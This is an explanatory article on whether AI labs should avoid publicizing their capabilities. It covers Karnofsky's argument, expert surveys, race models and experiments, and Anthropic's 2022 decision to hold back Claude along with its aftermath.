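# Should AI Labs Avoid Publicizing Their Capabilities? The Norm Against Hype and Its Critics

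## What the norm asks of AI labs, and why it was proposed

The restraint norm is a proposed rule that AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, should avoid publicity and releases that are likely to speed up AI progress. Its supporters, who mostly have Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in mind, think that advanced AI could end in catastrophe and that the world needs more time to learn how to build it safely. They worry that news of a striking new capability may feed a race by attracting investors and start-ups and by scaring existing rivals into hurrying and cutting back on safety. The best-known act of restraint is Anthropic's decision in 2022 not to release its first Claude model. Critics reply that people and governments cannot prepare for capabilities they have not heard about.

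In this debate, "hype" means any publicity that excites interest in AI's power, even if it is accurate, so the norm covers more than exaggeration. An honest video of a model doing something new can attract as much money as a dishonest one, and perhaps more, because it holds up under scrutiny.

### What a lab can hold back

A lab can hold back promotion, such as launch events and bold claims by executives. It can also hold back demonstrations, in which outsiders watch a model perform but cannot use it. It can hold back the model itself, keeping it inside the company or opening it to a few testers. Or it can hold back research papers that explain how to make models more capable.

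A lab can release a model with only a plain notice, or demonstrate one that nobody outside the lab can use. Skipping a launch event loses a lab some attention, while withholding a model loses it revenue and possibly its place at the public frontier, the level of the best released models. Promotion shows rivals that something is possible or that it sells, while a research paper may show them how to do it. A released model falls somewhere between, because competitors can probe it. In *How to think about slowing AI*, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman lists both deploying models and publishing research among the ways labs intentionally leak their work, and adds that one lab's progress tends to boost the others.

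Labs also withhold information to prevent misuse, which is a separate concern from racing. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, for example, is a project on how researchers should publish in view of malicious use, accidents and other unintended consequences. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) mentions research on models that discover new drugs, which someone could use to design biochemical weapons. Because the danger lies in the content, a lab can often address it by cutting the dangerous details or vetting the people who get access, but these measures do little about a race. An investor who reads the censored paper still learns that the method works, which may be enough to persuade them to fund a competitor. Conversely, a technical appendix could help someone poison people without generating any excitement about the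 research.

The norm also allows disclosure, which means giving the public, governments or auditors factual information about capabilities and risks without promoting them. A lab could skip the launch video and still publish the results of its capability evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do), or brief officials in private. Disclosing results without publicizing them is harder than it sounds, since even a sober report of a startling result can make headlines.

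### Karnofsky's argument

A weaker version of the norm was already common among people worried about AI. In December 2022, Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that this community should seriously consider slowing AI research instead of dismissing the idea. She observed that people had historically ignored strategies for actively slowing AI, but that "don't actively speed up AI progress" was popular.

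Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, turned that sentiment into advice for companies in February 2023, in an essay on his blog Cold Takes titled *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*. The essay starts from the view that the world is not ready for "transformative AI", roughly AI powerful enough to remake society, and would be better off if it took longer to arrive. Karnofsky gave three reasons. He hoped general understanding of the risks would grow with time. He thought the work most likely to help was in its very early stages: alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), safety standards backed by monitoring, and strong security against theft. He feared that if too much money came in too fast, many incautious companies would race to build transformative AI with little regard for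 the dangers.

Only the fear about money is specifically about publicity. The hope for wider understanding and the need for more safety work would support delay by any means, including regulation. The case against hype therefore depends on the claim that publicity brings in money, and that this money goes to people who care less about safety. Karnofsky asserted this but offered no data.

He concluded that, by default, the fewer "flashy demos and breakthrough papers" a lab puts out, the better. He did not propose a ban, because labs need to recruit staff and raise funds, and he wanted careful labs to succeed and stay capable of building cutting-edge systems. He described balancing these aims as a tightrope. He wanted labs to set up a process, perhaps an advisory board or an internal task force, to consider how each paper or product would affect the world as well as the company's profits. One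 of his sample questions was whether to put out a product that might lead to more hype and acceleration, that is, faster AI progress or more money and talent going into it.

Karnofsky wrote that, for the risks that concerned him most, the hype from seeing what a system can do might be more dangerous than direct harms such as its use to make pornography or misleading images. He still supported versions of the restrictions some labs place on those uses. He also suspected that releasing models openly for anyone to use would add to hype.

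Karnofsky answered two objections. One was that it was too late, because AI was already all over the news. He replied that media attention fades quickly once the announcements stop, that AI still could not do many things that would cause a sensation once it could, and that investment had plenty of room to rise. This reply supports the claim that another spectacle can add to the hype even when there is already a lot of it, but it doesn't establish how much one lab's silence would reduce it.

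The other objection was that hype helps society understand what is coming. Karnofsky doubted that people would take away the right lesson, because the risks are hard to grasp and it is easy to conclude instead that AI is powerful and scary and that "people like me" had better be the ones to build it. He also expected developers to patch visible misbehaviour with fixes that only appeared to work, which would reassure people for bad reasons. And he expected change to come too fast, once powerful AI existed, for society to adapt to each risk as it appeared. He even said that AI companies generally should not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, though he thought relationships with policymakers could be good. Others would call drawing governments' attention to AI disclosure rather than hype.

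In a footnote, Karnofsky gave two reasons someone might want AI development to go faster. Someone happy with today's balance of power between countries might want transformative AI to arrive before that balance worsens. Someone else might fear that delay lets computing power accumulate, so that when transformative AI does arrive, people can run far more copies of it and events move faster. Karnofsky did not refute either point, but he gave more weight to the chance, which he put at 10% or more, that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, with safety work still at an early stage. He also accepted as valid the argument that acceleration might be worthwhile if it helped a particular, careful company win. This is the biggest weakness in the norm as he stated it, because anyone who gives that argument enough weight can justify nearly any launch. His best guess was that hype and acceleration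 are bad, but he did not think this was clear-cut.

Karnofsky disclosed in the essay that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI and held equity in both. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Karnofsky joined the company in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview. The norm's best-known advocate therefore had a personal stake in the labs from the start, though this does not obviously explain his advice, since a lab that gives up publicity risks losing customers and investors.

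By 2025, his view of the race had also become bleaker. He told 80,000 Hours that many developers do not secretly wish to slow down, because they doubt the risks or do not care, and that they would welcome a cautious rival's exit. He expected only a slight slowdown if everyone who shared his worries left the field. He was discussing quitting AI development, not publicity, so he was not retracting the essay. But in 2023 he feared that hype would create a crowd of incautious companies. If those companies now exist and want to race anyway, one lab can prevent less by avoiding hype.

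### What experts thought in 2023

Schuett and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveyed experts on the norm a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. They invited 92 experts from labs, academia and civil society and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements about what labs should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey concerned labs that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

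One of the statements was that labs should not release powerful models in ways "likely to create hype around AGI", for example by overstating results or announcing them in attention-grabbing ways. The table compares the answers with those on related practices.

| Practice | Answers | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hype when releasing models | 51 | 86.3% | 33.3% | 1.18 |
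| Do not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 37 | 56.8% | 21.6% | 0.64 |
| Publish views about AGI risk | 51 | 86.3% | 49.0% | 1.37 |
| Publish results of external scrutiny | 38 | 89.5% | 50.0% | 1.42 |
| Review research for potential harms before publishing it | 51 | 98.0% | 74.5% | 1.69 |

Only one respondent disagreed with the norm, and six were neutral. But support was weaker than for most practices in the survey. Avoiding hype ranked 40th of 50, and the average practice had a mean of 1.39. Schuett and colleagues found the merely moderate agreement "perhaps surprising". The wording may partly explain it. The norm covers both exaggeration, which hardly anyone defends, and attention-seeking, which is the part that matters for a race. Someone who objected only to exaggeration could well have chosen "somewhat agree". This is a guess, because the researchers did not ask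 for reasons.

Lab employees were not unusually reluctant. Their mean score was 1.24, compared with 0.82 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any single statement, but the groups were small.

Experts were less supportive of restraint when it meant keeping a product off the market. The statement against deploying models far more capable than existing ones, which the survey labels "avoid capabilities jumps", drew the most disagreement of any statement, at 16.2%. Fewer people answered it because it was optional, so the comparison with the hype statement is slightly imprecise. Still, a gap in support of almost 30 percentage points suggests that many experts who wanted labs to avoid hype did not want them to delay releasing products.

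Most of the experts surveyed wanted labs both to avoid hype and to publish more about risk. Of the 51 respondents, 44 agreed that labs should avoid hype and 44 agreed that labs should publish their views about AGI risk, so at least 37 must have endorsed both. Of the 38 who answered the question on external scrutiny, at least 27 must have wanted labs to avoid hype and the results of that scrutiny to be published. There was less agreement about whether demonstrations count as promotion or disclosure. One respondent suggested that labs should show policymakers and the public what their models can do before deploying them, which runs against Karnofsky's default.

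The GovAI team chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance for its survey, including Karnofsky, rather than polling AI researchers at large. The team also suspected that the abstract wording of its statements had raised agreement throughout the survey. The results show that the norm had wide but mild support in the community it came from.

### Stein-Perlman's advice to labs

Stein-Perlman's practical advice from the same months included only part of the norm. *Ideas for AI labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), first posted on 24 April, collected proposals for what labs should do about extreme risks. The 9 July version has no entry on hype. It points readers to Karnofsky's essay and the GovAI survey, and itself recommends that labs "minimize/delay the diffusion of their capabilities research". In support, it cites, among other things, a goal from Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate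 goals in AI governance*, which was to move researchers away from always publishing everything right away. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked specialists about 53 such goals in late 2022 and received 107 replies, but it shares the summary of results only on request.

Stein-Perlman's series *Slowing AI* (2023) goes a little further. It lists possible interventions, including reduced investment in labs and a culture of publishing less, but again does not mention hype. A companion post, *Stopping dangerous AI*, adds slow deployment and limits on access to models. It also recommends that labs publicize warning signs and "maybe make demos of scary AI capabilities", on the theory that frightened governments and rival labs might help slow AI development. Karnofsky, by contrast, expected such fear to make people want to build the technology themselves. Stein-Perlman was tentative about these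 ideas, labelling the companion post an unfinished draft and rating both it and the list of interventions among the "bad" entries in the series index.

He observed in that draft that DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already seemed to be withholding some research on dangerous lines of work. That is weak evidence that they had adopted the norm. Karnofsky's essay suggests asking whether a company would have made a supposedly public-spirited decision anyway for commercial reasons, and any company has a strong commercial reason to keep its methods from competitors. If a company gave up a launch event or a profitable release, that would be better evidence that it had adopted the norm.

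By October 2024, the distinction between keeping methods secret and being open about results was explicit. In *What AI companies should do*, Stein-Perlman (2024) told responsible labs to inform policymakers about AI capabilities and to publish their evaluations for dangerous capabilities. In a footnote, he told them not to publish research that boosts capabilities, especially research on training, unless it improves safety.

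## How publicity could speed up a race, and the evidence that it does

Karnofsky feared that publicity would bring in money and new competitors, and the evidence on whether it does comes from the history of a few famous models. Labs might also cut back on safety when they learn how they compare with their rivals. The evidence on that comes mostly from game theory, plus one online experiment.

### How GPT-3 spread

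OpenAI announced GPT-3, then an unusually large language model, in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier traced how other developers came to build similar models. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. Among the factors that made it easier or more likely for others to build such a model, he ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models.

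Publicity mattered so much, in Cottier's view, because OpenAI's richest rivals, Google and DeepMind, already had the computing power, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. They just had not appreciated how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. Once they knew about GPT-3, they built their own models, and DeepMind had a better one, Gopher, within seven months. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another six months would have passed before anyone else made the same discovery, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months.

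This differs somewhat from what Karnofsky feared. Cottier was 85% confident that the only developers of publicly known models like GPT-3 in the two years after its release were AI companies with more than $10 million and their partners. Most others could not afford the computing power. That looks more like established companies changing direction than many newcomers entering the field, though a well-funded start-up would also fit Cottier's description.

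It is also unclear which publicity influenced rivals. OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until about 11 July, then rose sharply as early users posted examples of it writing working code. Cottier could not tell whether Google and DeepMind had reacted to this excitement, to the paper or to inside knowledge. He also warned that many of his conclusions rested more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. His study is decent evidence that knowing about GPT-3 sped up rivals, but weaker evidence that hype did.

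Cottier had some evidence that delaying publication slows the spread of similar models. He estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine months. Both labs seemed to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thought both delays had probably slowed the spread significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

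### ChatGPT's quiet launch

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with very little promotion. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the company published a blog post, its chief executive Sam Altman sent a single tweet, and the team called the product a "low-key research preview". Simon Willison (2023), a software developer, quotes a report that many employees did not notice the launch. Some who did notice bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but more than a million people had used it within five days.

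Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported on 21 December that ChatGPT had led Google's management to declare a "code red". By late January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features that year. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also brought the company's founders back to help.

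Microsoft also announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, after ChatGPT came out. But the two companies had been discussing further funding before the release, so ChatGPT's fame cannot explain the whole deal. The timing fits Karnofsky's worry about investment, but it does not show how much Microsoft would have invested anyway.

Most of the publicity came from users and journalists. OpenAI had roughly followed a narrow version of the restraint norm by skipping the launch event and keeping expectations low, but ChatGPT still set off a scramble. OpenAI's customers were already making wide use of the underlying technology, the GPT-3.5 family of models, but now anyone could try it by typing a question. To avoid alarming Google, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the chatbot off the market or limit who could use it.

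Google's alarm is also weak evidence that hype itself speeds up a race. Google makes much of its money from search, and ChatGPT offered people another way to get answers. Even if nobody had written about ChatGPT, Google would have had reason to hurry once its users started to leave. Publicity surely made the threat visible sooner, but nobody can say by how much.

Three years later, Google similarly alarmed OpenAI when it released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 to enthusiastic reviews. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman told staff in a memo on 1 December that OpenAI was in a "code red" of its own. He wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and more personalized. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT*, he also promised a new model the following week and said that it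 beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

This is a clear case of one lab hurrying after another lab's release, but it provides little evidence about safety. Briefly's *In 2022, Google declared a 'code red.'* lists OpenAI's postponed projects as advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. Those are commercial projects, and postponing them to improve a chatbot need not make anyone less safe. The pressure also began before Gemini 3, since OpenAI had already started a "code orange" effort in October, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025).

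### What OpenAI's forecasters predicted

OpenAI itself studied whether a launch could speed up the race. It released GPT-4 in March 2023 and described this work in the model's system card (a document on risks and safeguards), which is part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI defined "acceleration risk" there as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner.

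OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to the GPT-4 launch, such as its timing, its communications strategy and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The changes they predicted would reduce acceleration included waiting another six months and publicizing GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

This supports the norm, and it comes from a lab with a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. But OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and did not say how many forecasters took part, which indicators they used or how large an effect they expected. A forecast that delay would help "somewhat" would justify much less sacrifice than a forecast of a large benefit.

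OpenAI added that its recent launches had shown the limits of quiet communications, particularly for new capabilities that are easy to use. The description fits ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not name it. The company also judged that GPT-4's most likely international effect was to raise demand for competing products in other countries. This is close to Karnofsky's worry about new competitors, except that here the product itself creates the demand.

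OpenAI did not wait the extra six months, but it wrote that acceleration risk was one reason it had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launch. An earlier version of the document gave the figure as eight months, while the current version gives six and notes that some of the safety work began before that. OpenAI did not explain why it decided against the longer delay, or how much of the original wait was due to fear of a race rather than ordinary testing.

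### When rivals know where they stand

Publicity could make a race more dangerous even if it attracted no money or new competitors. A lab that learns a rival is close behind might skip safety work to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem. It was a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016.

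In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, differences in capability tend to outweigh anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in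 which no team could gain by changing only its own.

In the first case, two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 2 know neither their own capability nor the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, or ε/2, and each extra win is worth 1. But it also adds a disaster risk of ε to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the chance of disaster is 0.

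Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team takes more risk because it expects to lose otherwise. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability, and the more capable team wins. Capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, and the higher of the two averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The team behind gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will cut safety to overtake if it can do so with any safety left. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety level to match the gap. A leader that is 0.3 ahead keeps a safety level of 0.3, while one that is ahead by 1 or more can maintain total safety. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

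The table gives the chance of disaster in this case and in two others, worked out from the same formulas.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Three teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 1/3 (33%) | 0 |
| Only their own | 1/3 (33%) | 1/2 (50%) | 5/9 (56%) |
| All capabilities | 5/12 (42%) | 17/32 (53%) | 5/12 (42%) |

The zeros support secrecy less than they seem to, because a lab that keeps quiet about its capability still knows what it is. Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams might in effect not know their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is harder to believe of labs that already sell competing models. If labs do know their own capability, secrecy can at best lower the risk in the original case from 42% to 33%.

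Secrecy can also increase the risk. In the last column, where both µ and *e* are low, the risk is higher when teams know only their own capability than when everyone knows everything. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out this reversal.

The model doesn't include publicity, and the number of teams is fixed during a race, but comparing races between two and three teams gives a rough idea of how a new competitor would affect the risk. If teams know only their own capability, adding a third team raises the risk from 33% to 50%, about twice the increase from revealing both teams' capabilities in a two-team race. More teams usually increase the risk, but when µ is high and teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce it because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win.

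In this model, harm comes from competitors having accurate knowledge of each other's capabilities, however they get it, so a dry table of test results would be as dangerous as a flashy launch. This is awkward for supporters of the restraint norm, because anyone who uses the model to argue against hype also has to worry about disclosure, which the norm allows.

### Races that the leader can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. It builds on the same model to study states racing to field a dangerous military technology, and adds a measure of "decisiveness", meaning how much a small lead improves a competitor's chance of winning. At zero decisiveness, every competitor is equally likely to win no matter what it does.

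When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to get ahead. In a highly decisive race, the second effect is stronger, so public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues found in their main case. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer. If luck plays a large enough part, nobody gains much by cutting safety, and the race is safe whatever the competitors know.

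In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observed that leading AI labs regularly published their results while investing heavily in safety, contrary to what the older model predicts. They suggested that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They warned readers not to put too much weight on any one model, including their own.

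The effect of publicity on safety depends partly on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody knows. The commercial race does not look very decisive so far. ChatGPT alarmed Google in 2022, but Google was still able to alarm OpenAI in 2025. A race to AGI could be more decisive if the first lab to build it could use it to pull away from the others. Secrecy would then be more valuable near the end of the race than it is now.

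### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went further won a prize worth £2.

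Unsafe choices carried a risk only for the winner, or for both players in a tie. The more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but people did not. They had also predicted that people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played, but it had no significant effect.

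The results relevant to races came from later, exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and had an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the figure fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

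The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis (*p* = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that being ahead made them slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

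The players were also risking a few pounds of their own money, whereas a lab that cuts corners may endanger other people. Every player could always see both companies' progress and previous choices, so the experiment cannot show whether players would have been more careful if they had not known who was ahead.

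## Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, and what followed

Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees when it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and chose not to release it. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME, that chief executive Dario Amodei made the decision that summer. Amodei knew a release could bring fame and money, but he did not want to trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so Anthropic kept testing Claude internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4.

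### Two explanations, three years apart

Anthropic explained the delay six days before the launch, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It also aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It had decided to use Claude for safety research first, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

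In the same essay, Anthropic explained why it would not stay far behind its rivals. It thought that some dangers might appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a lab with outdated models would do worse safety research. Anthropic wanted neither to hasten the deployment of dangerous technology nor to be so cautious that its research suffered. It called this a balancing act but gave no rule for choosing between the two aims when they conflict.

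Amodei emphasized the race more in February 2026, on Nikhil Kamath's podcast *WTF Is*. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company released its model, he said, the race had begun and Anthropic felt free to release Claude. He thought waiting had probably gained the world a few months, and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

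The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic had also warned in 2023 that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, and Amodei had told Perrigo in 2024 that he feared a race. But the accounts imply different tests for when a lab may release a model. In 2023, the test was how far Claude was ahead of public models. Anthropic said this gap had narrowed, not that it had closed, so Claude may still have been ahead when deployment began. Amodei's later version asks whether someone else had already started the race, a test that would hardly restrain any lab today.

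### How much time the delay bought

A lab that waits can hold off a race only until the first rival releases something similar. By that measure, Anthropic's wait lasted about three months, which fits Amodei's estimate. He told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Claude may have affected the race even while Anthropic kept it off the market. According to Reuters reporting in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022, and Altman told his staff to get a competing product out as quickly as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later. OpenAI employees were already working on a chat interface and a "super-assistant", and managers had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. The story comes from anonymous sources, but it fits ChatGPT's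 modest launch.

If Reuters is right, a rough calculation shows how building Claude and then holding it back affected the timing of the rush, which began on 30 November 2022. Suppose that a public launch of Claude would have started the rush in late August, and that without the rumours OpenAI would have waited until mid-March 2023. Holding Claude back then delayed the rush by three months compared with releasing it, but building Claude brought the rush forward by three and a half months compared with never having built it. Both suppositions are shaky. OpenAI might have moved early for some other reason, or its March plan might have been delayed.

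OpenAI presumably hurried because it expected Anthropic to launch soon, so a public promise to wait might have calmed Altman more than silence did. But every other lab would also have learned from that promise that Anthropic had something worth holding back. Supporters of the restraint norm could instead conclude that Anthropic should have guarded the secret better.

The benefit of the three-month delay is hard to judge. If every later advance also arrived three months later, safety researchers gained that time when, as Karnofsky argued, the most useful work was in its very early stages. If chip production and research continued at the same pace, the labs could have caught up once the money arrived, and the benefit may have faded within a year or two. OpenAI's customers were already using the technology behind ChatGPT, so the delay probably held back the investment boom more than the research.

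No one can know whether Claude would also have caused the same frenzy. A chatbot from a little-known company of 50 people might have attracted far less attention than one from OpenAI, in which case Anthropic's restraint prevented little. Or Claude's release might have alarmed OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT in September.

The commercial cost is somewhat clearer. Perrigo judged that the decision had likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Daily Sabah reported that the company spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. But Anthropic might have lost the consumer market anyway to OpenAI, which had Microsoft's money. Fortune later reported that Anthropic, by then valued at $183 billion, had overtaken OpenAI and Google in business use by some metrics.

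Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. In his version, companies that take risks gain in the market and those that hold back lose. Anthropic held back and was worse off for it, and OpenAI released anyway. This is a strong argument against relying on one lab's restraint, but not against restraint that several labs agree to.

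### A costly signal, and a quarrel at OpenAI

Some researchers valued the delay for what it showed about Anthropic's intentions. In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions* at the Georgetown University think tank CSET. They studied costly signals, meaning statements or actions that cause the sender to lose something if they back down. Any company can easily claim good intentions, so an observer learns more from one that gives something up.

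The paper distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment, so that breaking its word damages its reputation. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities. It can accept installment costs, which it pays over time. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front but may recoup later, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

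Imbrie and his coauthors counted the delay of Claude as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes their view that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to cause.

This reading has two weaknesses. First, a sacrifice shows commitment only as far as the company expected it, and in 2022 few people expected a chatbot to be worth billions, as the low guesses at OpenAI about ChatGPT's audience suggest. Amodei knew he was giving up something, but probably not how much. Second, Anthropic also benefited from the delay. Perrigo reported that many people in AI safety found Amodei more credible because he had withheld Claude. A reputation for caution can also help a company recruit staff and raise money. These benefits make the delay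 look partly like a reducible cost, even if Anthropic never planned it that way.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper came out, and Altman was displeased that she had praised a competitor at OpenAI's expense. According to a New York Times story, which the Star-Advertiser also ran as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, Altman called Toner and said the paper "could cause problems", particularly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's data collection. She replied that it was merely academic and offered to write the board an apology, which he accepted. He then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her.

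Accounts of what happened next differ. People with knowledge of the conversations told the Times that Altman had called other directors and claimed that one of them, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. McCauley told her colleagues this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. According to The Decoder, Altman described his approach as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. In a May 2024 interview, Toner said Altman had lied to directors to push her out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

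The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was back within days, and Toner left the board. The paper was not the main cause of the firing. Toner said that directors were already seriously discussing removing him when the quarrel began, and she denied that a technical advance had frightened them. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board. It concluded that the firing had nothing to do with the pace of AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Toner has criticized OpenAI for not publishing the full results.

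Still, Altman's reaction is slight evidence that praise for one lab's restraint can put pressure on another, at least while a regulator is watching.

### The promise Anthropic may have made

Several people believed that Anthropic had gone beyond a one-time delay and would never advance the public frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly got the impression from talking to Amodei that this was company policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern described a similar conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only the second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to advance the public frontier before catching up.

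Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit that description, since neither matched GPT-4. Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, fit it less well. Perrigo wrote that it was, by some measures, the most capable AI system then available to the public, and Anthropic said the largest version, Claude 3 Opus, advanced the frontier. That June the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which TIME (2024) called its "latest broadside" in the race.

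Some defenders questioned whether Claude 3 had moved the frontier much. They pointed out that it did little better than the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks and worse than a later version, and that OpenAI was surely preparing something stronger. This is a fair point about the size of the advance, but it is less convincing as a defence of the supposed policy, under which Anthropic would have waited for OpenAI to go first.

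Others replied that Anthropic had never promised anything. Its wish not to speed up capabilities appeared in one line of *Core Views*, in a passage about research it did not publish, and a wish is weaker than an intention or a commitment. Critics answered that too many people had formed the same impression, over several years and from several employees, for it to be a simple misunderstanding. They added that the impression had helped Anthropic, because people who worried about a race were more willing to fund it or work there.

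Anthropic employees who discussed the matter informally said the company had never explicitly committed to staying behind the frontier, though this might have been its priority in practice for a time. Critics complained that the company itself had issued no statement clarifying its position.

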